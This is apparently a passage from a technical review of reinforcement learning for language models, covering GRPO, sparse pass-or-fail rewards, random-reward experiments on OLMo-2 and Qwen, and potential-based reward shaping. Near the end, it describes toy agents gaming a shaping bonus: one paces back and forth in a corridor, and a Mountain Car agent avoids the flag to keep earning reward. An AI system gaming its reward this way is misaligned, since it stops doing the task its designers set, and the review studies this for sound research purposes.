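Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, controlled difficulty by changing the length of this opening. The training set had about 6,800 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the model made 8 attempts at each. Every 10 steps, the algorithm adjusted the length of the openings so that about half of all attempts would succeed. The openings got shorter as the model improved, and the algorithm removed them completely towards the end of training. The model learned only from the text it wrote itself. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems, without openings,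 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. All the trained versions used the same amount of computation, apart from a one-time calibration for the adjusted openings.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8 |
| GRPO | 30.1 |
| GRPO with 16 attempts per group | 31.7 |
| Imitation of the solutions, then GRPO | 33.1 |
| GRPO with openings of fixed length | 36.2 |
| GRPO with adjusted openings | 48.2 |

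The openings give the model information that the reward does not contain, but this information alone does not seem to explain the gain, because the model that imitated the same solutions before GRPO did much worse. Openings of fixed length also helped less, because the problems became too easy as the model improved and nearly every attempt succeeded. The trained model solved, on a single attempt with no opening, about 17% of the problems that the original model never solved in 16 attempts.

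The gain over GRPO was 22.2 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 18.1 points for the model in the table, and 9.2 points for one with 4 billion. One would expect this if weaker models waste more of their attempts on problems they can't solve. Beliaev tested only mathematics and did not release the training code, and the method needs a worked solution to every problem.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work out where attempts should begin. Under simplifying assumptions, the gradient estimate is least noisy if the algorithm samples each state in proportion to the product of how often the policy visits it and the standard deviation of the reward from there. They tested a small maze with a reward only at the goal. Early in training, the reward was informative only near the goal, which the policy rarely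 reached, so the best starting points were there. They moved back towards the entrance as the policy mastered the last part of the route.

Qu and colleagues made more of the hard problems solvable by giving the model short openings from human-written solutions. They also tried adding a bonus for more varied output, loosening the limits on each update, and rewarding the model for at least one success in several attempts, but none of these made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable. In another experiment, they mixed in problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, hoping that skills would carry over. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first but then levelled off below what the model achieved by training on the hard problems alone. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training favours problems that already yield reward. The factor p(1 − p) is consistent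 with this explanation, since it is about 210 times larger at a pass rate of 30% than at 0.1%.

### Problems the policy already solves

The signal also vanishes as p approaches 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on this kind of training, notes that the range of prompts a model can still learn from shrinks as the model improves. On any one problem this is just a ceiling effect, but a policy can be close to the ceiling on its training problems and far from it on the tasks the designer cares about.

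In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied training on problems that a model already solves almost every time. Their model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, made 128 attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems. It never failed on 2,455 of them and failed between one and seven times on another 2,147. They trained the model on those 2,147 problems with 16 attempts per group, and its average accuracy on five other sets of problems went from 40.6% to 40.7%.

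They then took one failed attempt at each of these problems, cut it off at a point from which about half of the model's continuations reached the right answer, and had the model continue from there. Training from these partial attempts raised accuracy to 44.5%, slightly above the 44.0% reached by training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty. The model was practicing how to recover from errors that it seldom made when it started from the beginning. It had no better reasoning to copy, because the partial attempts contained its own mistakes and no part of a correct solution.

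In the ordinary training on these problems, some groups contained both successes and failures. With between one and seven failures in 128 attempts, the formula for mixed groups gives an expected 12% to 59% of groups mixed at the start. The model still learned almost nothing, which is consistent with a gradient that is small even when it isn't zero.

The pass rate doesn't have to be exactly 50%, because p(1 − p) is still three quarters of its maximum at 25% and 75%. When Kim and colleagues aimed for those two rates, accuracy was 44.2% and 43.9%. Beliaev likewise found little difference between targets from 37.5% to 62.5%, but a target of 12.5% was clearly worse.

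At 40.6% accuracy, the model still had plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling effect on the true objective doesn't explain why it gained only 0.1 points. A policy can therefore stop learning from a perfectly correct reward while it still has a lot to learn. Kim and colleagues did not train an earlier, weaker version of the model on the same problems, so they did not show directly that the reward had once been more useful.

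### The same reward with a different algorithm

So far, the objective has been to maximise the average pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the pass-or-fail reward but changes the objective to the average of log p, where p is the pass rate on a problem. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so problems with low pass rates get much more weight.

In the two-action example, the exact gradient is now 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when the policy is weak. Reaching a pass rate of 0.5 takes 2.6 times as long from 0.001 as from 0.1, compared with 76 times as long before. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which is about maximising the expected reward, but it means the flat landscape comes from the reward and the algorithm's objective together.

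The practical version of the method, MaxRL, can only approximate log p from a limited number of attempts. It subtracts the group's mean score and then divides by that mean, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With 16 attempts, each right answer gets the following advantage:

| Right answers in the group | Mean subtracted only | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no right answer | no right answer | no right answer |
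| 1 | 0.94 | 3.87 | 15.00 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one experiment, an image classifier received a reward of 1 for naming the right class. An ordinary policy gradient made almost no progress from a low initial pass rate, even with very many attempts per image. With enough attempts, MaxRL came close to standard supervised training, which uses the correct labels directly. In another experiment, small models learned to navigate mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than a method that only subtracts a baseline did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128.

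The length of training also affected which method did best. When a small language model trained repeatedly on one set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and the baseline method improved faster than MaxRL and peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. A designer who stopped after 10 passes would have concluded that MaxRL learned less from the reward.

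A reward R can be uninformative only relative to a particular policy π, algorithm L and budget B. If its usefulness, U(R; π, L, B), is near zero, we can't tell from that value alone which of the four to change.

But a better algorithm does not fully solve the problem. MaxRL makes no update when every attempt fails, and the maze models first needed a short phase of supervised training so that they would sometimes succeed. Other methods can update the policy even when every attempt fails. Zhang, Han and colleagues, for example, treat 0 successes in 8 attempts as an estimated pass rate of 10%, so every failed attempt gets a negative advantage. This makes the failed answers less likely but gives no information about which untried answer is right.

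Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. They prove that if the starting model produces the right answer with probability α, the number of answers the checker must score grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If the model guesses at random, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so an answer of 20 symbols with 10 options for each would take on the order of 10²⁰ checks. If the checker instead confirms each symbol as the model writes it, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the length, and the same model can learn the answer in a few hundred checks, up to a constant factor.

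## One reward given to models at different stages of training

If a policy's chance of a first success determines how much it can learn from a pass-or-fail reward, then changing that chance should change how useful the reward is, even with the same network and algorithm. Researchers can test this by altering a model before reinforcement learning begins, or by giving the same reward to checkpoints from different stages of a model's ordinary training.

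### Raising and lowering the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one particular line from a film. The reward was 0 if the exact line was missing and between 0.5 and 1 if it was there, depending on how much other text the model added. Before reinforcement learning, they made two altered versions of each model. They trained one on the line, mixed in with other film quotations, so that it started out more likely to produce it. They trained the other to avoid the line until it almost never produced it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples in which each version produced the line before and after reinforcement learning.

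| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The outcome depended more on how likely the model was to produce the line at the start than on its size. The largest unmodified model learned nothing, because it never produced the line. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter model made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly.

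Clay and colleagues also tried a reward based on edit distance, the minimum number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. The unmodified 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this reward, compared with 10.0% with the pass-or-fail reward, so the model could learn and that pass-or-fail reward was the obstacle.

The edit-distance reward did worse than the pass-or-fail reward for the version of that model with a raised starting probability. The ranking of the two rewards therefore reversed with competence, the case that Razin and colleagues' theorem left open. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too much credit for near misses, which would matter little until a model can get close to the right answer. The result comes from one small model on a toy task, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how common it is.

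A repeat of the experiment used a competition mathematics problem whose answer is 117. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, started with a pass rate of 3.9%. The pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%, while a reward with partial credit for five steps of the solution raised it to 92.2%. When the starting pass rate was 26.6%, the pass-or-fail reward raised it to 85.9% and the partial-credit reward to 86.7%. Partial credit added 82 percentage points for the weaker version and less than one for the stronger. However, training and testing used the same single problem, so a model could succeed just by learning to write 117.

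The version trained to avoid the answer never gave it under either reward, although its partial-credit score rose to about 0.6 out of 1. It evidently learned much of the solution but still avoided the final answer. A model trained this way may not be a good stand-in for one that is simply weak.

### Checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2

Ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once. Mao and colleagues studied this using the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on 3.896 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. They then trained it on a smaller selection of higher-quality and task-focused text, a phase called mid-training.

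Mao and colleagues took 25 checkpoints from the first phase and 12 from mid-training, and trained each one on generated arithmetic word problems. Each run had 500 steps of GRPO, with four attempts at one problem per step. Each checkpoint had four runs with the correct reward, which was pass-or-fail on the final answer, and eight with the random reward, which was a coin flip for each attempt. The table shows some of the results on 200 separate problems, with gains in percentage points.

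| Tokens seen (billions) | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain, correct reward | Mean gain, random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 462 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 839 | 3.5 | 27.6 | −0.5 |
| 3,896 (end of first phase) | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 into mid-training | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |
| 13 into mid-training | 19.0 | 80.4 | −11.8 |
| 50 into mid-training | 20.5 | 78.9 | −6.7 |

Mao and colleagues divide this development into three stages. A *dormant* model, such as the one at 34 billion tokens, gains almost nothing from either reward. A *receptive* model, such as the one at the end of the first phase, gains a lot from the correct reward but little from the random one. An *autodidactic*, or self-taught, model, such as the one at the start of mid-training, can gain from both.

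The first two stages fit the claim that a reward can be uninformative to a weak policy and useful to a stronger one, since the reward, algorithm and budget were the same. The early checkpoints were not incapable of learning in general, either. On another task, the model had to answer questions from a list of invented facts, such as which of four cities a person lives in. The checkpoint at 462 billion tokens went from 3.0% to 97.0% and 97.5% in two runs with a correct reward, while its best run in arithmetic ended at 8.5%. Receptiveness therefore belongs to a model and a task together. (Naming one of the four cities at random would have scored 25%, so many of the model's first answers were presumably not in a usable form.)

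The finding for the third stage is much less certain. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four ended at 17.5% or below. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 points at only three of them. Of the 96 random-reward runs in mid-training, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some evaluation but only 15 ended at or above it, so further training on random rewards often undid the improvement. None of the 200 runs from the first phase ended at 50% or above. The average difference between the phases was 17.3 points, but it was not statistically significant after a correction for the 12 comparisons that Mao and colleagues made.

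The stages came in a similar order on other tasks and models, though the timing varied. On programming problems, the correct reward barely helped most first-phase checkpoints but worked in every mid-training run. The last of four checkpoints of SmolLM2, a smaller model, was receptive but gained little from random rewards. In OLMo-3, a newer model, random rewards produced large gains late in mid-training.

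Other things besides competence changed between these checkpoints. Mid-training included similar arithmetic problems and changed the learning-rate schedule. The random-reward runs also had an extra term in their training loss, so the two rewards were not compared under identical conditions. Still, from 462 billion tokens onwards the correct reward had the higher average gain at every checkpoint, so the ranking of these two rewards did not reverse. This is little evidence about rankings in general, because no designer would seriously consider using a random reward.

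### Equal accuracy and unequal prospects

The OLMo-2 checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5% accuracy. With the correct reward, four runs from the first checkpoint averaged 5.3%, and the best reached 8.5%. Four runs from the second averaged 31.1%, and the best reached 55.0%. Four runs are too few to estimate the size of the difference well, but other checkpoints also show that starting accuracy does not predict final accuracy well. The checkpoint at 3,893 billion tokens started at 1.5%, and all its runs ended at 83% or higher. The one at 1,678 billion started at 6.5%, and its runs ended between 3.5% and 60.5%.

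Reachability, the measure of competence based on further training, describes what accuracy misses here. In symbols, for a checkpoint θ, a budget B and a set 𝔄 of permitted training procedures, it is

Reach_B(θ) = sup over A in 𝔄 of E[ J(A_B(θ)) ]

A_B(θ) is the model that procedure A produces within the budget, and E averages over the randomness in training. The supremum, sup, is the highest value the procedures can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Subtracting J(θ) from it gives the greatest possible improvement. The definition of 𝔄 has to specify what data, feedback and updates a procedure may use, because a checkpoint's reachability can depend on these rules.

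The expected gain from training on one permitted reward is therefore a lower bound on the greatest possible improvement. A failed run doesn't prove that a checkpoint has low reachability, since another permitted procedure might succeed. The definition doesn't guarantee that training on a correct reward does at least as well as training on a random one, although Mao and colleagues treat this as proved. Their inequality compares random-reward training only with other procedures that use no information about correctness.

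The two checkpoints at 3.5% show that this accuracy is not a sufficient measure of competence, but the pass rate might still be. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy by having the model take the most likely token at every step. During training the model samples its answers, so it may sometimes produce a right answer even if its most likely answer is wrong. Three mid-training checkpoints solved 0% of the programming problems by the accuracy measure and still reached between 18.5% and 27.0% with the correct reward. They must have sampled some correct programs during training, because groups in which every program failed would have taught them nothing. The checkpoint at 839 billion tokens may likewise have had a higher pass rate than the one at 462 billion.

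The results also depend on the scoring rule. At the end of the first phase, OLMo-2 often answered a problem and then made up another, and the scorer could take a number from the invented problem as the answer. When Mao and colleagues scored only the text before the new question, this checkpoint's starting accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%. A good part of its 79.5-point gain may therefore have come from learning to stop after answering. Under the same rule, the first mid-training checkpoint scored 14.5%, so the earlier checkpoint was more accurate.

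### How a random reward can change a policy

A reward assigned by coin flip contains no information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer checker with any other would leave random-reward training statistically unchanged, because the training does not depend on the checker. For a given group of answers, swapping the rewards of zero and one reverses the sign of every advantage. The original and swapped rewards are equally likely, so the policy gradient is zero on average.

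A single update is usually not zero, however, so the policy wanders. For a small learning rate η, the expected effect of one simple gradient step on a smooth measure of performance f is roughly

(η²/2) · tr(H C)

C is the covariance of the gradient estimates, which describes how much they spread in each direction, and H contains the second derivatives of f. The trace, tr(HC), adds up the curvature of f, weighted by this spread. Performance rises on average if f mostly curves upwards in the directions in which the updates vary, and falls if it mostly curves downwards. Both C and H depend on the policy. The formula can't predict the experimental results, because accuracy isn't smooth and the optimiser transforms the gradients, but it shows why updates that cancel on average can still have an effect.

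One control tested whether the learner matters apart from the answers it writes. Mao and colleagues had the last first-phase checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint each write four answers to each of 500 problems, and rewarded every answer by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same rewards, and repeated the experiment 16 times.

| Answers written by | Learner | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
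|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-phase checkpoint | First-phase checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| First-phase checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | First-phase checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The attempts and advantages were identical for both learners, so any systematic difference had to come from the learners. But only one of six planned statistical tests was significant after correction. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint changed more, in either direction, than the first-phase checkpoint when both trained on the first-phase checkpoint's answers. Under the scoring rule that ignores invented questions, the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39%, while the first-phase checkpoint fell from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it trained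 on. Training therefore did affect the first-phase checkpoint, but the main scoring rule hid its decline.

In the other control, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint on random tokens instead of arithmetic questions. The first condition kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the labels for question and answer. In the second, the whole prompt was random tokens. They ran each condition 32 times with random rewards and tested the model on real problems, on which it had scored 20.5% before this training.

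The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5%, while every evaluation without it was between 14.5% and 23%. But the average with the instruction was only 17.5%, below the starting accuracy. Half of the runs with the instruction moved more than 10 points up or down, and none of the runs without it did. Only four gained more than 10 points, too few to establish that the instruction makes improvement more likely. The experiment is good evidence that a task cue makes the model change more, but not that the change is usually an improvement.

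### The dispute over random and wrong rewards

Interest in random rewards began with a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, reports that random rewards in that study raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Even rewarding wrong answers helped. But Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

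Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, which limits how far GRPO encourages a token's probability to change. With the usual limit of 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops at 0.6 if it began at 0.5, and at 0.012 if it began at 0.01. Clipping therefore allows larger increases for behaviour that is already common. For Qwen, such behaviour includes reasoning in computer code, which tends to help it with mathematics.

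Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by turning clipping off. The same Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping had affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the training objective was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped part. Mao and colleagues also saw gains of more than 10 points in five random-reward runs in which clipping never took effect. So clipping does not seem necessary for the gains, although it may affect training stability.

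Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during its original training. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that as the Qwen model trained on wrong rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to it, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo-2, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a group of middle layers that appear to trigger the recall of memorised answers. On LiveMathBench, which they treated as free of leaked problems, the gains were small, and the model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random.

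Memorised answers probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. They can't easily account for OLMo-2's gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, especially as Yan and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised benchmark answers. OLMo-2 had seen similar problems in mid-training, so it may well have known how to solve the new ones without having memorised their answers. It is also unclear how much its arithmetic improved. All 15 random-reward runs that ended at 50% or higher scored below 50% when answers had to be in the requested format, and 11 of them scored zero.

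Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit more from random-reward training. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training without clipping, before the training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. A smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not make similar gains, even though it may also have seen the test data. Whether a model counts as strong depends on how hard the problems are. On harder competition problems, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fluctuated without improving much, while the Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B made steady early gains.

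Chen and colleagues analyze a group of G answers, n of them right. Under a correct reward, the right answers together receive an advantage of n(G − n)/G, before any division by the standard deviation. Under coin flips they receive zero on average, so the expected loss of advantage is also n(G − n)/G. With p = n/G, this is G · p(1 − p), the familiar variance factor multiplied by G. The loss is small for a strong model because it would have learned little even from a correct reward. But the loss is just as small for a model that gets 2 of 16 answers right as for one that gets 14 right. Chen and colleagues also prove that, once more than half the answers are right, rewarded mistakes cause a shrinking share of the loss. That helps explain why coin flips do less harm to a strong model, but not why its accuracy should go up.

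Model strength alone doesn't explain the OLMo-2 results either. The checkpoint 13 billion tokens into mid-training was more accurate than the one at 5 billion, but it lost 11.8 points on average, while the earlier checkpoint gained 26.8.

Clay and colleagues argue instead that the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under random rewards when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 varied conversations, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. They think random rewards reinforce the model's existing tendencies when the prompts are narrow, but weaken its general abilities when the prompts are broad. The two sets also differed in size, so repeated training on the same few problems could be part of the cause.

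They also gave random rewards to a version of OLMo-3 that had already learned to follow instructions. Training on 100 mathematics problems made the model more confident in its answers but reduced its accuracy on school arithmetic from 86% to about 32%. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62%. High starting accuracy on a benchmark is therefore not enough to make random rewards helpful, although the training problems may have been harder for this model than the arithmetic test.

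## When extra rewards for progress stop helping

If a sparse reward teaches a weak policy nothing, the designer can add a shaping reward F for intermediate progress and train on R + F. The task reward R remains the measure of success. The contribution of the extra reward is then

U(R + F; π, L, B) − U(R; π, L, B)

which is the additional gain from including F, for the same policy, algorithm and budget.

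An extra reward becomes redundant when the learner has already acquired what the reward helped it learn, so the reward's contribution falls to zero. It becomes distracting when it starts to pull the policy away from the task, so its contribution turns from positive to negative. Some extra rewards are wrong from the start and hurt even beginners.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping reward that can't change which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. A step from s to s′ then earns

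F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The proof adds up these rewards over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

1. The step that arrives in a state sₖ adds γᵏΦ(sₖ) to the discounted total.
2. The next step leaves sₖ and subtracts γᵏΦ(sₖ), which is the same amount.
3. All the potentials in between cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).
4. If the attempt goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, with the same result.

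The shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does, so they change every policy's return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If attempts stop after 30 steps and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the learner keeps γ³⁰Φ(s₃₀), a reward for ending in a promising state without completing the task. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that designers who have a network learn the potential must explicitly force its final value to zero, because training won't necessarily do so.

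Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward for transitions, apart from rescaling the task reward, can make a bad policy the best one in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to make such changes safely.

### What is left for shaping to do

The same cancellation works from any state and after any first action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s, and let primes mark the values under the shaped reward. For every policy,

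Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the potential Φ(s) from both Q and V, so Φ(s) cancels in the advantage, Q − V, and A′(s, a) = A(s, a). The policy gradient depends on the reward only through the advantage, so a learner with exact values would make the same update with or without shaping, however weak its policy was.

Potential-based shaping can therefore help only by making up for something the learner gets wrong or leaves out. The learner may have an inaccurate critic or a short horizon. If an agent adds up rewards over only the next n steps, shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) to its total, so the potential stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The worm-eating birds that planned only a few steps ahead had this limitation. Once the horizon covers the rest of the task, the final potential is zero and this benefit disappears. Shaping can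 also improve poor exploration. If an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value and all its estimates are equal, the potential can change what it tries first.

None of this applies to GRPO when it scores only complete answers. Without discounting, potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every answer in a group, where s₀ is the problem before the model has written anything. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes this constant, so shaping has no effect on a group in which every answer is wrong.

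The partial-credit rewards that Clay and colleagues used can rank one failed answer above another, because each keeps the credit it has earned. For the same reason, these rewards are not potential-based, so the guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not cover them.

### A corridor with a blank critic

We can see how shaping becomes redundant in a simpler corridor without the key. The learner can step forward, step back or stand still. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. Let V(s) be the value of square s under the best policy, which always steps forward. V is 1 next to the goal, 0.9 one square further away, then 0.81, and so on. Suppose the designer knows these values and sets Φ = V, with a potential of zero at the goal.

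Many algorithms estimate the advantage of a single step as

δ = reward + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate of the value. A blank critic estimates 0 everywhere, so δ is just the reward for the step. Under the task reward, that is 0 for everything except entering the goal. With shaping, the learner gets these signals:

- For a step forward, V(s′) = V(s)/0.9, so the signal is 0.9 · V(s)/0.9 − V(s) = 0. Entering the goal also gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.
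- For standing still, the signal is 0.9V(s) − V(s) = −0.1V(s).
- For a step back, V(s′) = 0.9V(s), so the signal is 0.81V(s) − V(s) = −0.19V(s).

Four squares from the goal, V(s) is 0.729 and a step back loses about 0.14. The learner can therefore learn that stepping back is a mistake before it ever reaches the goal. The update makes stepping back less likely, which makes stepping forward more likely.

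If the critic has learned V, the task reward alone produces the same signals. The table shows these signals for squares not next to the goal.

| Critic | Reward | Forward | Stand still | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Task only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | Task and shaping | 0 | −0.1V(s) | −0.19V(s) |
| Has learned V | Task only | 0 | −0.1V(s) | −0.19V(s) |

The shaping reward gave the learner knowledge that the critic later acquired from experience, and at that point the reward became redundant.

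The match between the last two rows is not special to this corridor. For any potential and any critic,

reward + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) = reward + γ[V̂ + Φ](s′) − [V̂ + Φ](s)

A shaped learner with critic V̂ has the same temporal-difference error δ as an unshaped learner with critic V̂ + Φ. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a similar result for learners that keep a table of action values. A shaped learner whose table starts at zero makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table starts with the potentials. The two also behave identically if they choose actions only by comparing values within a state, for example by taking the highest. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a better first guess of the values, which matters less as the learner gains experience.

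Bahrpeyma warns against applying the equivalence to every algorithm, especially those that use neural networks. For example, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to every potential made shaping more effective in deep reinforcement learning, although in the idealised theory it should make no difference.

A first guess can also be bad. If the designer gets the sign wrong and sets Φ = −V, the blank critic gives 0 for a step forward and +0.19V(s) for a step back, so the shaping drives a beginner away from the goal from the start. But it's still potential-based, so it doesn't change the best policy, and a learner that explores enough will eventually correct the error.

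Shaping can also become redundant too early. Go back to Φ = V, and suppose the policy never reaches the goal. Its value under the task reward is 0 everywhere, so its value under the shaped reward is −V(s). If the critic learns this exactly, the signal for a step back is

−0.19V(s) − 0.9 · 0.9V(s) + V(s) = 0

The shaping reward no longer gives the policy any information, even though the policy still fails every time. Shaping helps only while the critic is wrong about the current policy, so the policy has to improve before the critic becomes accurate. The critic's accuracy is therefore the aspect of competence that matters most here, and the pass rate doesn't measure it.

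### Progress rewards that become distracting

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. The standard example is a simulated bicycle that went round in circles, which according to Bahrpeyma motivated their theorem. With a potential based on closeness to the goal, riding away would have cancelled the reward the agent received for approaching.

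The corridor shows when a reward like the bicycle's becomes harmful. Suppose the learner gets a bonus b for every step forward, with no penalty for stepping back and no time limit. From the square next to the goal, it can enter the goal and receive 1 + b. It can also step back and forward forever, which is worth 0.9b/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b.

| Bonus per step forward | Return for entering the goal | Return for pacing forever |
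|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.42 |

Pacing is the better choice when the bonus exceeds about 0.27. Below that, the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in this corridor, even though it isn't potential-based. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged in every environment, but it may stay unchanged in a particular one.

A bonus of 0.3 can still help a beginner that has never reached the goal by getting it to walk forward and so find the goal. Once a policy walks straight to the goal, the same bonus becomes a distraction, because the policy can earn more training reward by pacing, which lowers its true performance to zero. How quickly this happens depends on how soon the learner tries pacing. Under potential-based shaping with a positive potential, a step forward and back from s would lose 0.19Φ(s), so pacing would never be worthwhile.

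Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) found something similar in *BAMDP Shaping*, using a standard test problem called Mountain Car. An underpowered car starts in a valley and must reach a flag on a hill, but it first has to drive up the opposite slope to build enough momentum. The task reward is −1 per time step, and an attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps. They trained the car with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method with a critic, and added a reward for the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley.

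Early in training, the car got further up the slopes with the extra reward than without it. Later it learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the attempt and stopped the extra reward. This is close to a case of early help followed by harm, but a car that climbs higher without reaching the flag still scores −200 on the task, so the extra reward may never have improved the task score.

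Lidayan and colleagues then used that distance as a potential. The car no longer avoided the flag, but it learned no faster than with the task reward alone. They suggest this was because the shaping reward penalised the car for rolling back down, which it has to do to gain speed. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but not that it helps a learner find that policy.

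### Shaping as a correction to what the learner knows

To explain when extra rewards help, Lidayan and colleagues treat the learner's knowledge as part of its situation. They divide the value of a situation for an ideal learner, one that makes the best possible use of its experience, into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is the reward this learner would expect from its current physical state if it had only its initial knowledge. The *value of information* is how much more reward it can expect because of what it has observed since.

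A real learner falls short of the ideal learner by the sum of what it loses each time its misjudgments lead it to a worse action. An extra reward can reduce this loss only by improving the learner's choices. For example, a reward for being near the goal corrects a learner that initially undervalues states close to it, and a penalty for bending a robot's joints too far corrects one that overvalues risky positions. Once the learner has corrected its own estimates, the extra reward can't improve its choices any further, and it may introduce a new error if it isn't potential-based.

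One experiment by Lidayan and colleagues shows such an overcorrection. An agent has ten pulls on two slot machines. One machine pays out 10% of the time and the other 90%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An outer training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent's strategy. Early in training, the agent switched between machines too much, so the researchers added a reward based on how often it pulled the machine that had paid out first.

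Using this count as a potential helped training find good strategies sooner and still reach the best one in the end. Using it as a direct reward produced agents that stuck with the first machine to pay out, even when later pulls went badly. If an agent chooses machines at random, the first payout comes from the worse machine about one time in ten, and the direct reward then favours staying with that machine. The extra reward corrected excessive switching, but it kept discouraging switching after the agents had stopped doing it too much.

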